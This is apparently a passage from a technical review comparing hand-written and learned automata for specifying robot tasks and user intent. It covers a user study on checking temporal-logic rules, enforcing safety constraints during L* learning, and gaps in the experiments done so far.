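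Fifty-five adults, mostly from the general public, took part in the study. Each saw ten maps with a set of rules in temporal logic and had to decide whether a robot that obeyed the rules would always win, which meant reaching a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. In two of the three groups, participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules before approving them, or one losing route that obeyed the rules before rejecting them. In one of these two groups, a program also checked whether each route obeyed the rules.

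| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| no examples | 62% | 20 minutes |
| examples | 66% | 36 minutes |
| examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Participants did better than chance (50%), but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. These results exclude eight people who gave up. Drawing examples roughly doubled the time people spent without clearly improving their answers, although a single session may be too short for the practice to help.

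The drawings may explain this. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the rules they were meant to obey. When the rules allowed a loss, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed them. These people understood the rules well enough to follow them, but had apparently found some winning routes and missed the losing ones. Successful demonstrations can likewise show winning routes without revealing the losing ones.

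This weakens the case for hand-specified models, since one of their main advantages is that people can review them. It also weakens the claim that people will understand a learned automaton because they can read it. The experiment used temporal logic, and a diagram with three states may be easier to follow than a formula with 43 to 97 symbols. But nobody has shown that people check automata more accurately than formulas, and a learned automaton has no author who can explain what each state is for.

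Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program look for edge cases, in which the robot obeys the rules but violates the user's intent. This is easier with two automata. A designer could write one, have L* learn the other over the same alphabet, and have a program find the shortest word on which they disagree. If one is the correct cup-and-kettle automaton and the other contains the false rule about a second cup, that word is *cck*. The person then judges one short scene instead of two diagrams. Comparing the automata doesn't reveal a mistake that both share.

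### Putting hand-written rules inside a learned model

A designer often knows a few things that must never happen but not everything the person wants. *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines a hand-written safety rule with an automaton learned from demonstrations. The automaton's probabilities represent the demonstrator's preferences. The paper compares intersecting the rule with the finished automaton to enforcing it every time the learner merges two states.

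Both methods guarantee that the automaton never accepts a record that breaks the rule, but intersecting afterwards can distort the preferences. Suppose the rule forbids switching on an empty kettle, and the recordings contain these actions:

| Kettle | Fills it | Switches it on | Takes out a cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| full | 0 | 9 | 1 |

If the learner merges the two situations into one state, it pools all 20 actions. The intersection later separates the situations again and removes the forbidden action, but the probabilities still come from the pooled counts. When the kettle is full, the automaton assigns a probability of 9/20, or 45%, to switching it on, although the person did so 90% of the time.

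To enforce the rule during learning, the program first converts it into a safety automaton. It then labels each state of the prefix tree with the state the safety automaton would be in at that point, and merges two states only if their labels match. This keeps "kettle empty" and "kettle full" separate and preserves the 90%. The proof assumes that no demonstration breaks the rule. If one does, the designer has to find out whether the rule or the demonstration is wrong.

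Watanabe and colleagues tested this on the familiar grid with lava, water and a charger, using five demonstrations from an earlier study. Without a safety rule, the result depended on how readily the learner merged states. With cautious merging, it learned that a wet robot must dry off before charging. It also learned that the robot must reach the charger one step after the drying tile, because every demonstration that used the tile happened to do this. With aggressive merging, it learned only that the robot must reach a charger.

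They then added a hand-written rule against touching lava and against charging while wet, and kept the aggressive merging:

| When the rule applies | Average error in the probabilities |
|---|---|
| after learning | 0.00165 |
| throughout learning | 0.0000742 |

Enforcing the rule throughout reduced the error by a factor of 22 and produced a smaller automaton. It also gave the lowest error in larger tests, where a program sampled the demonstrations from a known automaton. On this grid, however, the hand-written rule already specified most of the task. The method only had to learn the goal of reaching a charger and the preferences among routes from the demonstrations, so the test doesn't show how well it would find a rule the designer had forgotten.

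### What has been compared, and what is missing

These are the main comparisons so far, including some from earlier sections:

| Task | Models | Result | Real people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service robots in a clinic | hand-written model with two states; learned model with ten | learned model predicted success better in 18 of 18 cases | a user controlled the simulated people |
| Robot arm carrying a cup | hand-written list of features, with and without a confidence estimate | less unwanted learning with the estimate when a feature was missing | 12 in the main study |
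| Checking rules for a game | hand-written rules in temporal logic | 65% of answers correct | 55 |
| Grid with lava and water | learned automaton with a hand-written safety rule | 22 times less error when the rule applied throughout learning | no |
| Simulated aircraft, third task | learned automaton; hand-designed memory with four bits | success rates of 0.96 and 0.11 | no |
| Maze game, smaller mazes | learned automata; direct requests | 90% and 94% of games won | no |

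The studies that learned an automaton used simulated people, while the studies with the most real participants had no learned automaton. ENAP's robot experiments compared it only with neural networks, so they also don't show how a learned intent model compares with a hand-specified one.

The most important missing experiment would have real people use the same helper with three automata: one learned with L*, one written by a designer who has only a description of the task, and the intended automaton. The alphabet and planner would stay the same. Comparing the results for each of the first two automata with those for the intended one would show how much harm comes from learning errors and from the designer's omissions, respectively.

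Researchers could assign participants an intent in one part of a study, as in the table-setting experiment with 27 people, and let them choose their own in another. Nobody knows the intended automaton when people act on their own wishes, so participants in the second part would have to judge the helper's actions directly.

Such a study would need about 720 independent trials for each automaton to distinguish success rates of 90% and 94%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a larger difference would take far fewer trials.

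The studies also don't compare how much effort each approach takes. A designer might write a ten-state model in an afternoon, while L\*_SHA needed the equivalent of 511 hours of recordings. For a household with unusual habits, answering a few dozen questions might be quicker than explaining those habits to a designer.
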